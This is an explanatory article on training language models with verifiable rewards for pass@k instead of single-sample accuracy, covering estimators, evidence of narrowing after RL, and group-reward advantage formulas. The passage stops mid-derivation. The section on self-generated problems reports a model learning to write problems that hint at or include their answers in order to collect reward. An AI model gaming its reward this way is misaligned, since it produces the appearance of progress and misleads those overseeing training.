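# Training language models for pass@k and exploration instead of single-sample reward

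## Background: training on checkable answers, and what pass@k measures

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one of them. This repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here the policy is the language model, which defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

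Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's distribution over answers using a verifier, a program that marks an answer right or wrong. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the final result with a known one, and for a programming task, it runs unit tests. RLVR has become a common late stage in training models that reason through maths and code. It usually rewards each answer separately. Some newer methods reward a group of answers jointly, most often according to whether at least one of them is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

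### One training step on one problem

For example, the trainer might give the model the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", whose answer is 24, and sample n = 8 answers, called rollouts. If two rollouts end in 24 and the other six do not, the verifier gives reward r = 1 to the two and r = 0 to the six.

The success probability p is the chance that one sampled answer to this prompt is correct. We can't observe p directly, but these marks on the eight rollouts give an estimate of 2/8 = 0.25. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) state the standard aim of RLVR as maximizing the average of p over problems, which is pass@1.

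To raise p, the trainer needs to know in which direction to move the model's parameters θ. Written out in full, p is a sum over every possible answer y to the prompt x, with each answer's probability π(y|x) multiplied by its reward, and there are far too many answers to list. The policy gradient gets around this with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over samples:

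$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

This method computes the parameter change that would make each rollout more probable, weights each change by the rollout's reward, and averages the results. The update points in the right direction on average, but it is noisy. Most of the batch also goes unused, because the six wrong rollouts have a weight of zero.

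The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the average of b ∇log π is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout it applies to therefore does not change the expected direction, and a well-chosen one reduces the noise considerably. The difference, r − b, is the advantage, the signed weight by which training raises or lowers the probability of a sampled answer. One natural baseline is the mean reward of the other seven rollouts. With it, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29, so the wrong answers now contribute as well.

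Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), on which most of the later methods build, takes the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two correct rollouts each get an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. If only one of the eight rollouts had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65; if seven had been correct, each would have received 0.38. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a routine one. Dividing by the standard deviation also biases the estimate of the gradient of p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, without clipping and other additions, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. Because that function also increases all the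 way to p = 1, the best policy for a single prompt stays the same, but the relative weight given to different prompts changes.

When the eight rollouts are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The verifier scores only the finished answer, but training adjusts the probability of each token. The usual approach is to give every token the advantage of the whole answer, as in the training loop described in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026). If a rollout factorises 360 correctly but makes a mistake in the last multiplication, training therefore lowers the probability of the correct steps as well as the mistake.

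Generating rollouts is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts, and the gradient estimate becomes less trustworthy as the two drift apart. GRPO borrows its safeguard from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. Let w be the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the token had when the model sampled it. The clipped loss, in the form that Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, give for PPO, is

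$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\right]$$

where clip holds w between the two limits. (Trainers maximise this expression, or minimise its negative, hence "loss".) Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.30 at sampling. If it comes from a correct answer, the update pushes it upward until it reaches 0.36, and beyond that point the expression is flat and the push stops. If it comes from a wrong answer, the downward push stops at 0.24. The minimum handles drift in the wrong direction: when a token from a correct answer has somehow fallen below 0.24, the unclipped term applies and the push back up remains. Clipping is not a wall, since all tokens share the same parameters and updates meant for others can still carry this one past its limit. And with a single update per batch, w equals 1 throughout and clipping never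 comes into play.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For the next token it is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v)$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Suppose only four tokens are in play. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. If one has 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, it is 0.94. At 0.97 and three times 0.01 it is down to 0.17, and a model certain of its next token has entropy zero. Trainers usually track the average over all positions in the rollouts.

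A rapid fall in this average during training is called entropy collapse. Eight rollouts from a collapsed model are nearly identical, so their rewards tend to be equal, and a group with equal rewards yields zero advantage, as computed above. Entropy is only a rough measure of variety, though, because a model can split its probability between "so" and "thus" and still produce only one solution.

### From one sample to k

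Now let someone draw k independent answers to the prompt and count the attempt as a success if any of them is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one prompt

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the figure for a benchmark is the average of this over its prompts. Where rewards are graded, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, the counterpart is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. With rewards of 0 and 1 the two coincide.

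Average pass@1 does not determine average pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print three programming problems on which their model Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting those values through the formula gives:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
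| Problem with p = 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Problem with p = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average over the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |
| Formula applied to the average p | 0.358 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The last row is badly wrong because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k climbs steeply at small p and then flattens, so a very high p on one problem cannot make up for a tiny p on another. The same effect appears across the whole benchmark, where Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had a success probability near 0.288, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them, so the 30% left unsolved must be problems on which the model almost never succeeded.

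Measuring pass@k takes some care too. Drawing k answers and checking whether any is right gives a single yes or no per problem, which is a very noisy reading. Chen and colleagues instead draw n ≥ k samples (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Two of the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360 are correct, so c = 2. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight rollouts, and 15 of them use only the six wrong ones. The pass@4 estimate is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.786.

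Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that this estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average. Any four of the eight rollouts are four independent draws from the model, so the chance that they include a correct answer is pass@4. Checking all 70 subsets of four and averaging the results keeps the estimate unbiased and removes much of the random variation. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so a trainer with eight rollouts per prompt cannot get an unbiased estimate of pass@16.

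Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the formula, which here gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684, is a biased way to estimate pass@k for a single problem. The estimate is too low on average because the curve bends, so an observed rate below p lowers it more than an equally large error above p raises it. The same bend makes pass@k look too high when one averages p across problems before applying the formula.

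Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which of the k answers is right. Chen and colleagues report that a version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. Using the unit tests to choose among a hundred samples raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token raised it to 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated sampling therefore depended on having the unit tests.

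### Where the metric and the objective came from

The metric came from program synthesis. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into C++ and reported the "success rate at B", the share of tasks for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. A budget of 100 trials raised the rate from about 25% to 44.7%. The search tried each candidate program at most once, in order of probability, so the trials were not independent samples. Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, using independent sampling and the estimator above, and evaluations of mathematical reasoning later adopted it.

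Training on the best of several trials has a separate history, in reinforcement learning for games and mazes. A 2022 preprint by Koyamada and colleagues proposed letting an agent return to an earlier state, try again, and learn from the highest return among its attempts. For a language model, returning to an earlier state only requires submitting the same prompt again. Nishimori and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the preprint's, develop the idea as the ReMax objective. Walder and Karkhanis, at Google DeepMind, also trace the objective to the preprint. (*ReMax* (2023) describes an unrelated method with the same name, a less computationally demanding substitute for PPO in aligning language models.)

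ReMax is based on the argument that exploration is useful only if there will be another try. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate this with two slot-machine arms, exactly one of which pays out 1. The paying arm is A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. A player with one pull should always choose A, for an expected 0.75. A player who keeps the better of two pulls, and must use the same probabilities for both, does best by choosing A three-quarters of the time, for an expected 0.81. The second pull and the uncertainty about which arm pays are enough to make mixing the best strategy, without an added bonus for variety.

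RLVR usually lacks that kind of uncertainty, because the verifier always gives the same answer the same mark. Nishimori and colleagues point out that with fixed rewards, the best policy always picks the winning action, however many retries it has. Retries then change only how training reaches that policy, by weakening the push towards a single action as the success probability rises. So training for pass@k may not keep a model's answers varied on a prompt it has mastered.

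Ordinary RLVR samples a group of answers for every prompt, but it uses the group only to set the baseline and the scale. Walder and Karkhanis observe that it still rewards each answer separately, which optimises pass@1. But users often sample several times and keep what works, and evaluators report pass@k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues therefore ask whether models should instead be trained on the metric used to test them.

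Raising pass@1 can lower pass@k. For example, a model might start with a success probability of 0.5 on each of two prompts, and training might change it to 1.0 on one and 0.2 on the other. Average pass@1, the usual objective, would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but average pass@4 would fall from 0.94 to 0.80.

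## Measuring whether training has narrowed a model's answers

A trainer can check whether a run has narrowed a model's answers by giving the same held-out prompts (prompts not used in training) to the model from before the run and the model from after it, then comparing the results. A benchmark score based on one answer per prompt can't show this, because it goes up whether or not the answers have narrowed.

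### Two curves and where they cross

To compare a trained model with the untrained one, evaluators draw n answers to every prompt from each model, where n is at least the largest k of interest and is commonly 256. They count the correct answers to each prompt, compute pass@k with the unbiased estimator for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n, and plot each model's average across prompts against k. Both models need the same prompt wording, length limit and scoring rule, and comparable sampling settings, especially temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. If the trained model's curve starts higher and finishes lower, the untrained model is the better one to sample from at values of k beyond the point where the curves cross.

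In a hypothetical example, a model's success probability p is 0.1 on each of ten prompts before training. After training, p is 0.9 on five of them and 0 on the other five.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| After training | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

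Training more than quadruples pass@1, but the earlier model has the higher pass@k from k = 7 on. The trained model's curve is flat because extra samples help only on prompts where p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is neither zero nor already high, and no such prompts remain for it.

The curves can cross even if the trained model can still produce the solutions. If training had left the five bad prompts at p = 0.01 instead of 0, the crossing would move only from k = 7 to k = 8, but the trained model's average pass@k would reach 0.96 at k = 256. The comparison should therefore include pass@k at the largest k as well as the crossing. It should also include success counts for each prompt, since an average can hide gains on some prompts and losses on others.

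Those counts are noisy. A prompt with p = 0.1 yields no correct answer in eight samples 43% of the time. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a simple test for the case of 256 samples before training and 256 after. If the model's success probability has not changed and the 512 samples contain c correct ones, the chance that all c fall in the first half is

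$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 0.50 for c = 1, 0.25 for c = 2 and 0.03 for c = 5. A drop from one correct answer to none is therefore almost no evidence that the prompt got harder for the model, while a drop from five to none means it probably did.

### Base models overtaking their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, code and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). For mathematics, they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They drew 128 answers per prompt on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, two small sets of American competition problems.

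The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The comparison also included two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, chosen because they do well on AIME24. They started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark but fell behind as k grew. The pattern was the same on code and image problems.

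Lists of which problems each model solved are more informative than the curves. Of the 30 AIME24 problems, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but teaches it no new ones. To support the second claim, they measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a given model, and found that the trained model's answers were quite probable under the base model. But they checked only two problems, which is weak evidence for a claim about all of the trained model's reasoning. Their comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written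 solutions, is more persuasive because the distilled model's curve lay above the base model's throughout.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on those problems and on 821 held-out ones. Under GRPO the percentages moved like this:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 |
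|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the held-out gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which the model lost about seven problems in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, it gained three more points in pass@1 and lost roughly another 36 problems in pass@256. In a comparison of six training algorithms, where the GRPO entry is the 150-step model, three matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the held-out problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Narrowing therefore built up as training went on in this experiment, and it is not an immediate or universal effect of RLVR, at least up to k = 256.

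### Lucky guesses and bad reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random for each attempt would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a high score at k = 1,024 on short-answer mathematics is still weak evidence of ability, because repeated guessing can produce one.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from guessing by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed 12 questions that looked guessable because the base model sometimes answered them correctly without showing any working. Of the hardest remaining questions, the base model produced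 a sound solution to 5 of 6 (a seventh was set aside as ambiguous) and the trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they do not suggest that the base model was mostly guessing.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result with a stricter metric. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each sample's reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead of Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was trained from, at every K up to 1,024.

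How much this undermines the earlier results depends on the judge, because a small model may mark untidy reasoning as wrong, and base models write untidily. The base models also overtook the trained ones on code, where a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on short-answer mathematics, but it cannot fully explain why they overtake the trained models.

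Multiple-choice tests are even worse for this measurement because a model can get a high pass@k by guessing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@256 of 100% on MMLU-Pro before training and 90.6% after GRPO. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would also reach 100% in 256 attempts, and the base model's score doesn't show that it could solve the questions. The lower score after training does reflect a loss of variety, since the trained model had evidently settled on wrong options for some questions.

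Pass@1 comparisons are also biased, because base models often put a correct answer in the wrong place and get no credit for it. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct final expression anywhere in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the usual gain in pass@1 therefore comes from the trained model putting its answers in the required place.

### Whether longer training widens the range again

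Another reply is that the early studies stopped training too soon. Yao and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which much longer training led models to new kinds of solution, and work by Wu and colleagues in which RLVR occasionally produced correct answers outside the base model's reach. Yao and colleagues try to reconcile these findings with the narrowing by describing two stages of training.

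The argument concerns a single choice among tokens. The model gives each token v a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities π. With learning rate η and advantages A, the expected change in the score after one update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v) - \sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\Big]$$

Because of the factor π(v), the probability of a token the model almost never samples hardly changes, however good the token is. Suppose there are three options: a common one with a decent reward, a common one with no reward, and a rare one with the best reward. In the first stage, the model's answers narrow, as the decent option gains probability from the one with no reward and the rare one stays where it was. Once the decent option dominates, its 1 − π(v) is close to zero and it stops growing. The group's average reward is then close to the decent option's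 reward, so whenever the model samples the best option, that option scores above average and becomes more likely. Simulations of this three-way choice behaved as described.

The second stage happens only if the rare option has a higher expected reward than the common one. A verifier gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor a rare correct solution over a common one. Partway through an answer, though, a rare approach can still have a higher expected reward if it leads to a correct result more often than the common approach. The mechanism could therefore help a model find a more reliable method, but it gives no general reason to expect lost variety to come back.

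The experiments do not settle the question either. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems. Ordinary GRPO left pass@256 unchanged on AMC 2023 (97.5%) and AIME 2025 (46.7%), and raised it from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of two problems. A variant that used only the negative advantages, which lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly raising that of right ones, reached 66.7% on AIME 2025, six more problems out of 30 than GRPO, with about the same pass@1. This is evidence that the choice of update matters, but not that longer training helps. In the Omni-MATH run above, three times as much training made the losses larger. The prolonged runs by Liu and colleagues also periodically reset the optimizer and the reference model that anchors training, so length was not the only difference.

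### Which updates do the damage

Two papers from the summer of 2026 try to locate the losses. Yuan and colleagues blame overtraining, by which they mean continuing to update on problems that the model can already solve. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At k = 256, the slope of pass@k with respect to the single-sample success rate p is 256 when p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p = 1/8. If a problem gets one correct rollout in eight and its true success rate is also 1/8, raising that rate further adds almost nothing to pass@256. Ordinary training still updates on that problem, concentrating probability on the solutions the model samples most.

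Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Accuracy on held-out problems stopped improving after about five epochs. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

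Yuan and colleagues also followed individual problems on three held-out benchmarks. The base model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 tries and failed on 265. After 20 epochs of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711. They take the 38 as evidence that RLVR does teach new solutions, and that the larger losses hide this gain in the average.

Their own noise test makes this doubtful. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct samples after training. A problem that the base model has a 0.002 chance of solving per sample will produce no correct answer in 256 samples about 60% of the time, so the base model could already solve some of the problems counted as "unsolvable". The losses are much better established than the gains, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct samples before training.

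An intervention gives the overtraining account firmer support. When the team updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Restricting updates to problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. GRPO would get no learning signal from groups in which every rollout fails, but here each wrong answer received a reward of −1, so training made the sampled mistakes less likely and other answers more likely.

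From this they built a method that weights each problem by how much its pass@k is still expected to improve and skips problems with four or more correct rollouts out of eight. On MATH-500 it reached 75.6% in pass@1 and 96.6% in pass@256, against 77.5% and 93.0% for GRPO and 64.5% and 96.2% for the base model. It therefore kept the base model's range of answers, but its single-answer accuracy was about two points lower than GRPO's. Stopping training early gave some of the same benefit. With a related training method, stopping at epoch 5 instead of epoch 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% and lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

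These results all come from one run per method with one 7B model. Small benchmarks add more uncertainty. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, this team measured a pass@256 of 53.3% for the base model, while Yao and colleagues measured 46.7% for the same model.

The other diagnosis comes from a July 2026 workshop paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026). The paper calls a rise in pass@1 that comes with a fall in pass@k at large k "pass@k inversion", and locates it in "boundary prompts". The base model solves these prompts less than 10% of the time but has at least a 40% chance of solving them in 256 attempts, which puts p roughly between 0.002 and 0.10. At p = 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the prompt. Updates on other prompts still change the same parameters, so the model can lose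 the rare correct solution before training has ever sampled and rewarded it.

The arithmetic is sound and the sorting of prompts is useful, but the measurements are harder to rely on. Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary prompts by 39 points, averaged over three training runs. He also counts 654 lost boundary prompts and only 201 lost prompts in total, which is impossible. His pass@1 and pass@256 for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, although he describes a much longer training run. Zhou explains neither point, so his results should not count as independent confirmation.

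The two diagnoses lead to nearly opposite remedies. Yuan and colleagues put most of the weight on prompts where every rollout fails. Zhou samples the base model eight times on each prompt. If every sample fails, he takes the prompt out of ordinary training and penalises the model for drifting from the base model on it. He reports a pass@256 of 73.0% with this anchoring and 68.3% without, though the same doubts apply. Nobody has yet compared the two treatments under matched conditions. When Yue and colleagues applied a weak drift penalty to all prompts, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

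### Renewing the training problems

If a model's answers narrow because it keeps training on problems it has already solved, a trainer can also change the problems. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 12,000 competition problems with training on the same set plus 36,000 rephrased problems, and replaced the rephrasings with new ones at step 300. The larger set slowed the fall in entropy. Entropy began to rise when the rephrasings were replaced, and pass@32 improved most around the same point.

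An outside model that rephrases a problem can change its answer without anyone noticing, so Liang and colleagues have the model in training write new problems from its own correct solutions. The model first attempts a problem from the training set. If it succeeds only some of the time, the trainer shows it one of its correct solutions and asks for a new problem with the same answer. If the original problem asks how many divisors 360 has, the new one could ask how many different widths a rectangle can have if its sides are whole numbers and its area is 360. The answer is still 24, so the verifier can reuse the original answer. The model then attempts the new problem, and training uses its solutions to both problems as well as the new problem itself.

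The first version rewarded a new problem if the model could solve it at all. The model soon learned to write problems that hinted at the answer or included it. The final version rewards a new problem only if the model solves it in some but not all of its attempts. This removes problems that give away the answer, but the method still assumes that the answer it checks against is correct. A badly worded problem whose true answer is 20 would still pass if the assumed answer were 24 and some but not all of the attempts gave 24.

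With a 32B model, Liang and colleagues report gains of 18.3 and 22.8 points in pass@32 on AIME 2024 and 2025, where standard RLVR improved little. Across all their models and benchmarks, the average advantage over standard RLVR was about 3 points. The AIME gains were measured at k = 32, well below the values at which many of the crossings above appeared. They show that fresh problems help a model keep improving with moderate sampling, but it is unknown whether the base model would still overtake it at k = 1,024.

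### What to log during a run

The most direct measure of narrowing is pass@k on held-out problems, measured at several values of k, such as 1, 8, 64 and 256. Drawing 256 samples per problem takes too much compute to do at every training step, but it is practical at a handful of checkpoints. Pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is unsound. The average can also stay the same when the model starts solving one problem and stops solving another, so it is worth saving the number of correct samples for each problem too.

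Counting the distinct final answers per prompt requires no extra sampling, because the rollouts already exist. The count is easy to misread, because a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so the count falls as accuracy rises. It also doesn't measure variety in reasoning, since eight rollouts that all end in 24 may have reached it in eight different ways or in one. The count is most useful on prompts that the model still gets wrong, where a drop to one means that every rollout now gives the same wrong answer.

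The share of training problems solved at least once since the start of the run shows whether training is still reaching new ones. But this share can never fall, so it cannot reveal forgetting, and it rises even when the model learns nothing. For example, a problem with a 1% chance of being solved per rollout has an 80% chance of being solved at least once over 20 epochs of eight rollouts each. Logging the share solved in the latest epoch as well makes forgetting visible, though success on training problems can keep rising long after held-out accuracy has stalled.

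Entropy can be measured at every training step and gives the earliest sign of narrowing, but its average level doesn't reliably show how many different solutions the model can still produce. On AMC23, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, about the base model's level. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

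## Computing a reward for a group of samples

Training for pass@k changes only one part of the usual loop, the rule that converts the verifier's scores for n rollouts into n weights on their gradients. Several teams published such rules between March 2025 and June 2026. Most of these rules estimate the same gradient but differ in how noisy the estimate is, which matters because training often uses only eight or sixteen rollouts per prompt.

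### Giving every sample the group's best reward

The plain method treats k answers as though they were one long answer. Take the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360 again, two of them correct, and suppose the aim is pass@4. The trainer splits the rollouts into two groups of four and gives each group the highest reward in it, so a group scores 1 if any member is correct. The answers are independent, so the probability of a whole group is the product of its members' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The policy-gradient identity then gives

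$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)\,\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]$$

All members of a group get the same weight, so if a group contains one correct answer and three wrong ones, the update makes all four more likely. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "hitchhiking".

The gradient estimate is still correct on average. In a group of four, a correct answer always receives a reward of 1, while a wrong answer receives 1 only if at least one of the other three is correct, which happens 58% of the time when the success probability p is 0.25. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the expected gradient, so only the difference between the two average rewards matters, and it is 0.75³ = 0.42. Multiplying this by the four members gives k(1 − p)^(k−1) with k = 4, which is the slope of pass@k with respect to p.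 The rewards given to wrong answers cancel out over many batches, but they add noise within a single batch.

Suppose a toy model has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.25, the true slope of pass@4 with respect to this parameter is 0.32. The plain method's estimate of this slope from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the noise is larger than the slope.

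Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient's variance rises in proportion to k, because the group reward multiplies a sum over k answers. In ordinary training, the gradient is an average over separately rewarded answers, so its variance falls as 1/k. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of larger k when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 16 rollouts per problem, where the plain method did worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8. However, they define the plain method without a baseline, which somewhat favors their own alternative.

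### Paying a sample only for what it adds

The remedy that Tang and colleagues proposed in March 2025 is to subtract the best reward among the other k − 1 samples:

$$A_i = \max(r_1,\dots,r_k) - \max_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The subtracted term does not depend on answer i, so the expected gradient stays the same. The best answer now gets its margin over the second best, and every other answer gets zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group affects the gradient only if exactly one answer is correct, and that answer gets a weight of 1. If two or more are correct, the group would still have succeeded without any one of them, so they all get zero.

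In the toy model this cuts the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.26, but many groups contribute nothing to training. A group of k contributes only if it contains exactly one correct answer, which happens with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 4 this peaks at 42% when p = 0.25, and it is 4% at p = 0.01 and 0.4% at p = 0.9. The result also depends on how the rollouts are split. The two correct rollouts on the divisors of 360 land in different groups with probability 4/7, and then each gets a weight of 1. Otherwise they land in the same group, and none of the eight rollouts contributes to training. When Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with k = 4, the method had only a slight advantage over ordinary training.

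They also tried subtracting the group's mean advantage from each answer's advantage. In a group of four with one correct answer, the correct answer then gets 0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25, so the update also pushes down on the wrong answers. But each answer affects the mean that is subtracted from its own advantage, and this biases the gradient. Tang and colleagues show that the biased version maximises the best reward in the group after leaving out one member, averaged over the choice of member. Since the remaining k − 1 samples are independent, this objective is max@(k − 1). Setting k = 4 therefore trains for pass@3, which is a tolerable error, but setting k = 2 trains for pass@1, which is the ordinary single-sample objective.

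The same subtraction works for any score computed from k answers. In majority voting, where the system returns the most common of k final answers, a sample's advantage is the reward of the vote with that sample included minus the reward with it removed. The advantage is zero for every sample when the leading answer is ahead by more than one vote.

### Averaging over every possible group

Eight rollouts contain 70 different groups of four, but splitting them into two groups of four uses only two of the 70. Walder and Karkhanis's PKPO (Pass-at-k Policy Optimization, May 2025) averages over all 70. When rewards are 0 or 1, this average can be computed by counting, without listing the groups.

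Each rollout belongs to 35 of the 70 groups. If the rollout is correct, all 35 succeed, and its weight is 35/70 = 0.5. If it is wrong, its three companions come from the other seven rollouts, of which five are wrong. Ten of the 35 possible trios contain only wrong answers, which leaves 25 successful groups and a weight of 25/70 = 0.357. With c correct answers among n, the general formulas are

$$w_{\text{correct}} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{k}{n}\left[1 - \binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right]$$

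and the update adds up ∇log π over all n rollouts with these weights.

On average, the positive weight on wrong answers does not encourage exploration, although Walder and Karkhanis describe it that way. The bracket in the second formula depends only on the other rollouts, so a trainer can subtract it as a baseline without changing the expected gradient, which makes a wrong answer's weight zero. Without this subtraction, the weights are nearly as noisy as the plain method's, with a standard deviation of 0.38 in the toy model.

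The large gain comes from combining the two ideas. In each of the 70 groups, subtract the best reward among a sample's companions, and then average. A correct rollout on the divisors of 360 now earns credit only in groups that leave out the other correct rollout. There are 20 of these, so its weight is 20/70 = 0.286:

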